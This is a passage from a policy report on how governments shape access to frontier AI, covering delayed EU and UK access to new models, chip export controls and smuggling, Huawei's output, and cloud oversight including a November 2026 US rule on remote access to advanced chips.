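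By 1 June, Anthropic had told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA did not get access until September. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts the three-month delay from when Mythos 5 was released to selected partners. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the newer Mythos 5.1 had come out nine days before the Commission confirmed ENISA's access, and that ENISA did not have it.

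Some accounts give other dates. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (June 2026) lists ENISA among the organisations that already had Mythos, but the September reports suggest that ENISA had only been promised access. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* counts a five-month delay from April, when Anthropic announced the earlier Mythos Preview.

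The reasons for the delay are unclear. The American order of 12 June barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5, which could explain some of the summer's wait, but European officials had already been asking for weeks. OpenAI was much quicker to give ENISA access. According to Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber before it received Astra. ENISA's location in Europe therefore did not by itself prevent it from getting a powerful model promptly.

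It is also unclear how much the AI Act helped ENISA get access to Mythos 5. The Act's duties for developers of the most capable models became enforceable on 2 August, and the Commission said it would seek access if necessary. RUSI notes that the powers to demand information and carry out evaluations are in Articles 91 and 92. The Next Web cites Article 55 for the power to examine models, but that article sets out developers' own duties. The Commission exercises the powers in Articles 91 and 92 through its AI Office, whereas ENISA got Mythos 5 by agreement. RUSI adds that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because the office is a regulator. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received, so ENISA's results may not match those of other testers.

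### Britain's early access

AISI had tested Anthropic's June models before launch, but it did not get Mythos 5.1. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist.

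Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that a senior US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But AISI had tested Astra before its release only weeks earlier, so either the policy was newer than the official claimed or it allowed AISI to test models after the US government had finished.

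The dispute eased in October, when Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal by Washington that Narayan had lobbied for. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

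### What decides the order

Security explains much of who got new models first in 2026. A model that finds unknown software flaws is most useful to whoever has it first, so developers started with defenders, hoping they would repair their software before attackers got something similar. This favours organisations whose software many others rely on, many of which are American. The White House applied the same reasoning to the whole country when it put the security of American systems first, and it also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Developers have a commercial reason to cooperate, since giving the US government early access may help them win its contracts, as RUSI points out.

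Some countries are excluded from releases altogether. American sanctions prohibit most business with Iran and North Korea. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish lists of the countries they serve, which leave out China and Russia. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban to companies more than half owned by businesses from excluded countries such as China, wherever those companies operate. These restrictions work poorly for open-weight models, which reach every country at about the same time.

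Server capacity more often affects which customers get a model first than which countries get it first. OpenAI stopped accepting new users for Sora, its video generator, on launch day in December 2024 because of high demand. When OpenAI has enough capacity, it can release a model to many customers at once. GPT-6.2 Astra was available to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers on its first day, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

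Language can also affect where a model is first released. Google opened its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023, at first only in English. Bard reached the EU on 13 July, the day Google extended it to more than 40 languages. Law also contributed to the delay. Google had hoped to launch in the EU in June, but Ireland's data protection regulator objected that the company had not given it enough information about privacy.

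### Products delayed or withheld in the EU

Companies have blamed EU law for several other delays, though in the best-known cases the AI Act was not their main complaint. In June 2024, Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. It argued that making its products work with rivals' products, as the law requires, could weaken privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took the decision as an admission that the features would harm competition. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025.

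In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. When it published Llama 3.2 that September, the licence barred companies based in the EU from using the multimodal versions directly, although Europeans could still use products that others had built with them. Meta also postponed the European launch of its chatbot in June 2024, after the Irish regulator asked it to stop training on Europeans' public posts, and introduced the chatbot there in March 2025.

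These explanations deserve some scepticism, because companies that blame a law for a delay often want that law changed. The delay to Sora is harder to classify. OpenAI launched Sora in the United States and many other countries in December 2024, but not in the EU or Britain until the end of February 2025. The AI Act can't explain the whole delay, because Britain is outside the EU and had no equivalent law.

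The main delays of 2026 had other causes. OpenAI delayed Astra everywhere for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards after the attack on Hugging Face. The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came from the US government and cut off Americans as well as Europeans.

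## What can governments control through chips and other physical goods?

Governments often make foreign factories follow their safety rules, even though their officials have no power there. An Indian company that wants to sell a medicine in the United States needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which also expects to inspect the plant. The company can turn the inspectors away, but American law then treats the plant's drugs as unfit for sale, and the FDA can refuse them at the border. The FDA can also refuse shipments that merely appear to break the rules, without proving that they do. In 2008, it blocked more than 30 generic drugs from two Indian plants owned by Ranbaxy.

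The EU requires a national authority to approve each model of car before anyone sells it. The United States lets carmakers certify their own models, but its regulator can order a recall later. The regulator needs a company within its reach to carry out the recall, so American law treats a company that imports cars or tyres for resale as their manufacturer. In 2007, a small New Jersey importer, Foreign Tire Sales, had to recall about 255,000 Chinese tyres because some might lack a strip that helps keep the tread from separating. It had warned that a larger recall could bankrupt it, so making importers liable works only if they can pay for the recall.

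These methods work because a pill or a tyre has to enter the country before anyone there can use it. Customs officers can hold it, and a manufacturer that wants to sell there has to meet the country's rules. A hosted AI model never passes through customs, but the chips that train it usually do. The countries that sell advanced chips have most of the power, because buyers have few alternatives.

### From design to server

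Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips that AI developers buy. AMD, Google and Amazon design competing chips in the United States, and Huawei does so in China. Nvidia has no factory for these chips, so it sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which also makes chips for the three American rivals.

TSMC builds the chips on discs of silicon, using light to print the circuit patterns. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that can print the finest patterns. Tokyo Electron and other Japanese companies supply much of the remaining equipment, including machines that coat the discs with light-sensitive chemicals. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of this memory. TSMC or a contractor then packages the processor and memory together,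 and other companies build the packages into servers.

Any of these countries could hold up new AI chips worldwide, but they have mostly restricted sales to China. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its most advanced machines there, and since 2023 it has also required licences for some older ones. ASML can still sell other models and expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue this year, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. In 2019 it had tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, which showed how disruptive a supplier can be.

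Taiwan can refuse to ship the chips themselves. In June 2025, it began requiring permits for sales to Huawei and to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. By then, TSMC had not openly supplied Huawei for almost five years, because American rules had forced it to stop. South Korea can refuse to ship memory, but it had no comparable rule of its own in December 2024, when the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, including those by Samsung and SK Hynix.

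### How the United States decides for other suppliers

Washington does this through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to some goods made entirely abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers it. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024) sets out several versions. The version for advanced chips works like this:

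1. The item must be a direct product of listed American technology or software, or come from a factory where at least one essential machine is such a product. Testing machines count, and so do machines built outside the United States.
2. The item must be of a listed kind, such as a powerful AI chip or a server containing one.
3. The seller must know that the item is going to a listed country, or to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo. It doesn't matter where that company operates. American regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge.
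4. If all of this is true, American export law covers the item. The seller must then check whether the particular sale needs a licence, which BIS can grant or refuse.

Suppose TSMC makes an AI chip in Taiwan for a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia. TSMC needs the US government's permission even though the chip never enters the United States, because the factory uses American equipment, the chip is on the list and the buyer is Chinese. Nearly every advanced chip factory has some American equipment, so nearly all advanced chips meet the first condition. A broader version of the rule covers many more goods when they are going to certain named companies. BIS used it against Huawei in 2020.

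BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) applied the same approach to chipmaking machines. It can cover a foreign machine because it contains a chip that nobody could have made without American technology. BIS exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, but not South Korea or Taiwan. The Match Act, a bill before Congress, would put more pressure on the exempted allies. Eastland reports that under the bill, American officials would first negotiate with key allies, and the administration would then have to impose controls on foreign toolmakers directly.

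BIS added another control on chip factories in November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), chip manufacturers and packaging companies anywhere now need a licence to transfer certain AI chips unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status. Israeli designers cannot get authorized status, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. The rule also restricts Chinese companies' remote use of chips. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), licence requirements for advanced chips already covered about 40 countries, and the rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain US-related parties.

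The rule works because foreign chipmakers need American machines, spare parts and customers, and Washington can cut them off. It can also fine companies that have assets in the United States. Seagate, a hard drive maker, agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for selling Huawei foreign-made drives that BIS said the rule covered. American officials still need Taiwan's consent to search a factory there.

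An ally can obstruct US export controls if it objects strongly enough. In 1982, the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France told their companies to honour the contracts, and Washington dropped the measure within months. Taiwan would find it harder to defy Washington because it depends on the United States for weapons.

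### How much gets through

Smugglers have moved a lot of chips into China despite the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total at roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of China's AI compute. Such estimates are rough because nobody can count undetected shipments.

The researchers reached this figure by combining two estimates. For the first, they used indictments and press reports to count chips that had allegedly gone missing on the way to their declared buyers, and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced the total to allow for false allegations and failed attempts, then raised it to allow for undetected cases, assuming that roughly a quarter of diverted chips become publicly known. This gave about 530,000. For the second, they multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the likely sales of each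 and got about 700,000.

Two unproven cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the 282,000. In the larger, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. The indictment explicitly says that $510 million worth reached China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose Malaysian data centres appeared to hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it had imported. If those chips are elsewhere outside China, the total is considerably lower.

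CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, close to Epoch's estimate of 169,000. Epoch based part of its method on the CNAS model, so this agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would provide. Both estimates also have very wide ranges. At the top of Epoch's range for all smuggling up to the end of 2025, most of China's AI compute would come from smuggled chips.

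Still, buyers who evade the controls can pay one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price for smuggled chips. Large orders also attract attention. One broker's $120 million order triggered a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment had been properly installed. But Chinese law doesn't prohibit the resale of these chips, so American investigators have to catch them before they reach China. In May, Fortune (2026) described a growing list of prosecutions.

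### What Huawei can make

China could also use its own chips to make up the shortfall, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to have under 4 per cent of the total computing power of Nvidia's. It expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so those totals are equivalent to 880,000 and 23 million H100s respectively. Even at the extremes of Epoch's ranges, Huawei reaches only 6 per cent. These figures compare peak speeds on paper. Huawei's weaker software probably makes the real gap wider, though its chips compare better on how fast they can move data.

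Memory is the main bottleneck. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and most of the rest depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before the American ban took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

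Some of Huawei's past success also came from the suppliers that the controls were meant to cut off. When engineers took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, they found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei's 2025 chip sales are therefore a poor guide to what it can make without those suppliers.

### Licensed sales to China

The United States loosened its controls on some chips in January 2026, when it began considering applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers for use in the United States, outside testers in the United States had to check the chips, and buyers had to screen their own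 customers. Chips that entered the United States on their way to China also faced a 25 per cent tariff.

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing then restricted the imports. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Washington's allowance for each company was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so China was holding back nearly as much compute as Epoch thinks smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025.

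On 17 November 2026, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. It gave no reason and didn't say whether sales would resume. Licensed trade therefore needs a willing seller as well as agreement from the US and Chinese governments, and by late 2026 it had largely stopped.

### Do the controls help China build its own chips?

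Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that keeping American chips out of China gives the market to Chinese rivals. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that the bans also destroyed researchers' trust in American supply and made it rational for them to design models around other hardware. Some evidence supports this. According to Epoch AI, Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least on paper, during a pause in Nvidia's official exports.

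Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway. BIS points out that Chinese leaders have pursued an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades. Beijing also kept out most H200 chips even after Washington had approved their sale, which supports this view.

They also argue that a captive market doesn't help a company that can't make enough chips. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time, and 4 million in 2027. It still found that the combined computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent, because Nvidia would be making more and better chips. Extra orders can pay for new factories, but they don't supply the Dutch and Japanese machines that the factories need.

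The reply is convincing for the next few years and less so after that. Under an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch thinks Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, up to a fifth of what Nvidia may make in 2028. Huawei's software could improve sooner. Its engineers once failed to get a DeepSeek training run to finish on Huawei chips, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. But Chinese developers that have to use Huawei's chips find faults that Huawei can then fix, so the controls probably speed up China's progress on software.

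### Why a chip control is not a safety rule

A chip control affects who can train a large model, but does not by itself set standards for the model. The conditions on the H200 licences, for example, cover sales volumes, buyers and the chips' performance and security, but do not require the buyer to test a model for dangerous abilities or keep its weights safe. A developer in an approved country can buy as many chips as it can afford even if it is careless, while a careful one in China may get none. Export controls also have very little effect on frontier training by American developers in the United States.

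A supplier state could try to change that by making safety a condition of supply. Taiwan, for example, could refuse to make chips for any developer that skipped certain tests, including an American one. No supplier has tried this, and one that did would lose sales. The United States could also retaliate, because ASML's most advanced machines use light sources that the company builds in San Diego. After delivering the chips, the supplier would also need a way to check that the developer was keeping its promises.

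### Location checks

The most advanced proposal for checking on chips after sale is the Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025 and meant to stop smuggling. By 3 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the Match Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the three measures had good prospects, but none was yet law.

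The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to detect exported AI chips that have gone somewhere they shouldn't. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips as possible methods. To use location signals, a server at a known place can contact the chip and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. Slow replies are much less informative because the network might be busy.

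The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not confirm his account, but it then weakened the industry's objection at the end of November by announcing that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for American government audits.

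Tracking could make American chips less welcome abroad. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained tracking or remote shutdown features, and Nvidia denied that they did. Some researchers want chips that would stop working unless someone renewed a digital licence, which would give a government power over the chips long after they were sold. Nvidia has argued that hackers could exploit any such shutdown feature. A more modest location check would show where a chip is, but not what anyone is training on it.

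Much would depend on how the Commerce Department applied the law. The version that a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require surprise ones, so a smuggler might have time to prepare, according to the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). That version also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. The requirement applies to chips that companies export or transfer, so it would seem not to cover chips already in foreign data centres unless someone moved them.

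## What can governments control through data centres and cloud services?

Once a chip is running in a foreign data centre, the country that sold it can no longer block its export, but governments can still act in other ways. They can control the data centre's permits and electricity, regulate the company that runs it from the country where it is headquartered, and make use of the fact that customers have to identify themselves to someone in order to pay. Since November 2026, the United States has also claimed a say over who may rent American chips in other countries.

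### Three claims on one data centre

DayOne Nusajaya, the large AI site in Malaysia, belongs to DayOne, a Singapore-based company that began as the foreign arm of the Chinese data-centre company GDS. Any Nvidia chips in the building fall under American export law. Malaysian officials can therefore inspect the site, Singapore's courts can give orders to DayOne's directors, and the US government can threaten to withhold replacement chips. The servers may belong to a cloud company based in a fourth country, because companies like DayOne often supply only space, power and cooling.

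*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separates these claims by where the machines are, which country's companies run them and which country's companies designed the chips. It uses the public websites of nine cloud companies (three American, three Chinese and three European) to find where each rented out AI chips. The companies did so in little more than 30 countries. American and Chinese companies ran over 90 per cent of the locations, and most countries depended on American chip designs, above all Nvidia's. The census counts locations rather than chips, so a small cluster in Zurich counts as much as a huge one in Virginia. It also leaves out data centres that companies built for their own use.

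Richardson and colleagues tried to account for size by using public information to weight 775 data-centre projects outside the United States by the money invested in them. American companies operated 48 per cent of the total on this measure. The researchers call the figure an initial estimate, and investment is only a rough proxy for computing capacity because announced sums can cover land, buildings and phases that have not begun. The figure still suggests that Washington could give orders to the operators of roughly half the data-centre capacity outside the United States, including chips delivered years ago. A host government that paid to attract one of those operators has less control than it may have expected.

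### The CLOUD Act

The United States already uses its authority over cloud companies to reach data in other countries. In 2013, American investigators in a drug case got a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the law at the time did not cover data held abroad. Congress changed the law by passing the CLOUD Act in March 2018, before the Supreme Court ruled on the case. Under the act, a provider subject to American jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is. Microsoft's own staff can retrieve files stored in Ireland, so American officials don't need to go there.

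Investigators still need a warrant or another form of legal process. A provider can also ask a court to cancel an order if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure would break the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements. Customers elsewhere have less protection. In June 2025, Microsoft France's legal director told a French senator that he could not guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval.

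Prosecutors could probably use the Act to get training records that a developer keeps with an American cloud company, and perhaps the model's weights. But Congress wrote it for collecting criminal evidence, so it gives no authority to stop a training run or set conditions on one. The Act is still a useful precedent because it reaches the machines by regulating the company, and a legislature could write a safety rule the same way.

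### What a cloud provider can see and do

Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud companies could act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. The companies would protect the models on their servers, keep records of large customers, verify some of what those customers told regulators, and cut off customers who broke the rules.

A cloud provider already knows who is paying, what kind of chips the customer has, how many and for how long, because it has to send bills and keep its machines working. From that it can estimate the size of a training run. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 60 days. Each chip can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and training might achieve 40 per cent of that. The total is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4. The provider can also watch traffic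 between the machines, which is heavier and more regular in pretraining than when chips answer users' questions.

It is much harder to tell what the model is for. Providers generally promise not to look at customers' code and data, and some now sell "confidential computing", which encrypts data even while a chip is working on it. A provider would not normally know whether a customer was training a model on chemistry textbooks or on malware, or whether the customer had tested it for dangerous abilities. Training is also becoming harder to recognise from traffic patterns. In reinforcement learning, a growing part of post-training, the model spends much of its time generating answers for a program to score, which can look a lot like serving users.

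A customer can also hide by splitting its work among several providers or renting through shell companies. Regulators would need to combine records from competing firms to notice. The proposal adds little when the developer owns the data centre, as Google and Meta do, because the intermediary is then the company being supervised. The problem is milder for Amazon and Microsoft, which have invested billions of dollars in their customers Anthropic and OpenAI.

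Cutting off a customer is technically easy and can take effect within minutes. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. EU sanctions had disrupted a company in India through its American supplier, but that supplier was also answerable to Indian courts.

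The US Commerce Department took up part of the idea in January 2024, when it proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those training large models. The Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule. The Trump administration eventually attached conditions to the chips instead.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

American export rules have barred unlicensed sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies anywhere since November 2023. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) describes guidance from May 2026 confirming that this includes their foreign subsidiaries. But Chinese companies appeared to be free to rent the same chips in someone else's data centre, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to the sudden rise of Malaysia,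 Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of AI chips. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that in May 2025 BIS called supplying a cloud company that trained models for Chinese firms a "red flag" for possible military use. This warned sellers but did not require a licence for every such sale.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a company to get a licence before sending advanced chips or servers to any foreign data centre that it knows provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to restricted companies. These are companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The bureau decides applications case by case.

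The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. At that rate, 758 H100s are enough to cross the threshold, which is about 95 ordinary eight-chip servers. Five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200s would also cross it.

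A cluster of 758 H100s is tiny compared with a frontier site such as Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the equivalent of about 1,450 times as many chips. But it can still train a serious model. DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million hours of work by H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections and the same peak speed for this kind of work. At that rate, 758 chips would finish in about five months. The threshold is therefore high enough for small companies and university projects, but too low for a Chinese developer trying to keep up with the leaders.

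A developer cannot avoid the rule by renting 700 chips in each of several connected buildings, because the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centres", which share work or resources as a single system, even if they are only linked digitally. That covers large training runs, but a Chinese company could perhaps still serve users from many small, separate sites.

Chip sellers have to investigate the customers of the data centres they supply. National Law Review explains that a seller must get details of the data centre's own customer checks, including whether people or companies in restricted countries own or control any of its customers. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Holland & Knight point out that the requirement can also apply when a data centre serves a company from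 an unrestricted country that is training a model for a Chinese company.

The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a data centre in Malaysia that has served only local customers takes on a large Chinese one, its owner or operator needs a licence. Sellers must warn buyers about this requirement when they ship chips without a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Companies whose Chinese customers use the chips only to recommend products or content are exempt if they report the arrangement to BIS.

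| Situation | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| A seller ships chips to a foreign data centre that it knows will serve Chinese companies above the threshold | Licence for the seller |
| A foreign data centre with chips already installed begins such a service | Licence for the owner or operator |
| A foreign data centre provided such a service before 19 November 2026 | Licence by 17 February 2027 in order to continue |
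| A seller ships chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States |
| A Chinese company rents chips in a data centre in the United States | Nothing, because nobody has exported the chips |

### American operators and existing customers

Under the rule, American companies can receive chips in the five listed countries without the new country licence, provided the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The first reports were due on 1 December, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) finds no exception for American operators in the limits on Chinese customers. Oracle could therefore import chips for its own site in Indonesia without the country licence, but would still need a licence to rent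 a thousand H100s there to Moonshot. Holland & Knight also list a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved parties, but BIS's summary doesn't include the country among the five additions.

Data centres that already had large Chinese customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that BIS guidance on 1 December confirmed the deadline of 17 February 2027 for "some operators". Days earlier, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) had warned that it was unclear which arrangements qualified.

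BIS now says some of these services were illegal all along. The 2023 rule covered chips exported "for" a Chinese company, and BIS reads that word to include cases where such a company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. An operator that did so may have to admit a violation to apply for permission to continue. Many will feel misled, especially because BIS had told legitimate data-centre operators that its guidance on the licence requirement did not oblige them to stop using their chips "until further notice", as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* (2026) records.

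### Is the rule lawful?

BIS's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. A customer who rents a chip over the internet receives none of these. BIS used to agree, and WilmerHale quote its earlier guidance that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to" export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have explicitly given it power over cloud access. Congress had not passed the bill when BIS issued the rule, so BIS was in the awkward position of claiming a power it had recently asked Congress to grant.

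BIS answers that it is regulating the chips, not the service. Export law has long allowed it to block a shipment because of how the buyer will use the goods, and under the new rule, a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one counts as a "transfer (in-country)". This argument seems strong for new shipments, where a seller is exporting something, but it is weaker for a server that has been in the same rack in Johor for two years and only has a new tenant. WilmerHale adds that BIS does not identify in the rule which existing prohibition the February licences would lift.

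A court may not settle the matter soon. The 2018 Act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the law companies normally use to challenge American regulators, so a challenger would have to argue that BIS had acted entirely outside its powers or had violated the constitution. Many companies would also hesitate to sue an agency whose licences they need.

Foreign operators have another reason to comply, whatever a court might decide. BIS says that data centres which continue without a licence will "face future export restrictions", and a cloud company that can't buy new chips will soon lose customers to one that can. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion also risk penalties, including import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. American officials will depend largely on reports from sellers, operators and informants to detect evasion.

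The US government's commitment to the rule is harder to judge. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The law firm WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. BIS will also now decide, case by case, how many licences to grant.

### First reports from China

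The earliest reports concern the Chinese developers Zhipu and Moonshot. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Reuters, in The Business Times, 2026) reports that Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One unnamed source said the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot rents most of its training compute and prefers foreign providers. It usually releases a major model every six months, but reportedly expects the interval between releases to grow to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around the middle of 2027.

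Anonymous people made these predictions a week after the rule took effect and nearly three months before the February deadline. The rule also isn't the only cause of delays. Zhipu was already late, partly because American developers had become better at stopping distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that obstacles to distillation would affect smaller updates first, while the limits on remote access would mainly hurt the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. If he is right, the clearest evidence about the rule will come from what Moonshot and Zhipu release in the second half of 2027.

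Suppliers may have reacted faster than developers. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia told its partners to stop supplying servers to four Southeast Asian countries. It also mentions reports that Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Both accounts are second-hand.

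The American allegation that Moonshot earlier trained partly on restricted chips in Thailand is also disputed. China's embassy rejects it, and nobody has publicly proved it. If Moonshot did use servers there, whether anyone broke the law would depend on who bought the chips, what licences they had and, on BIS's reading of the 2023 rule, whether Moonshot used more than half of the data centre's capacity.

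Moonshot has been looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, Reuters reports. The threshold applies to American chips in every foreign country, including those in Europe, but a European provider with little experience of export law might be slower to ask questions. Moonshot could avoid the rule by using Chinese chips, if China could make enough of them. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. He expects the effects to vary between developers, because Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers do.

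### What the host state can do

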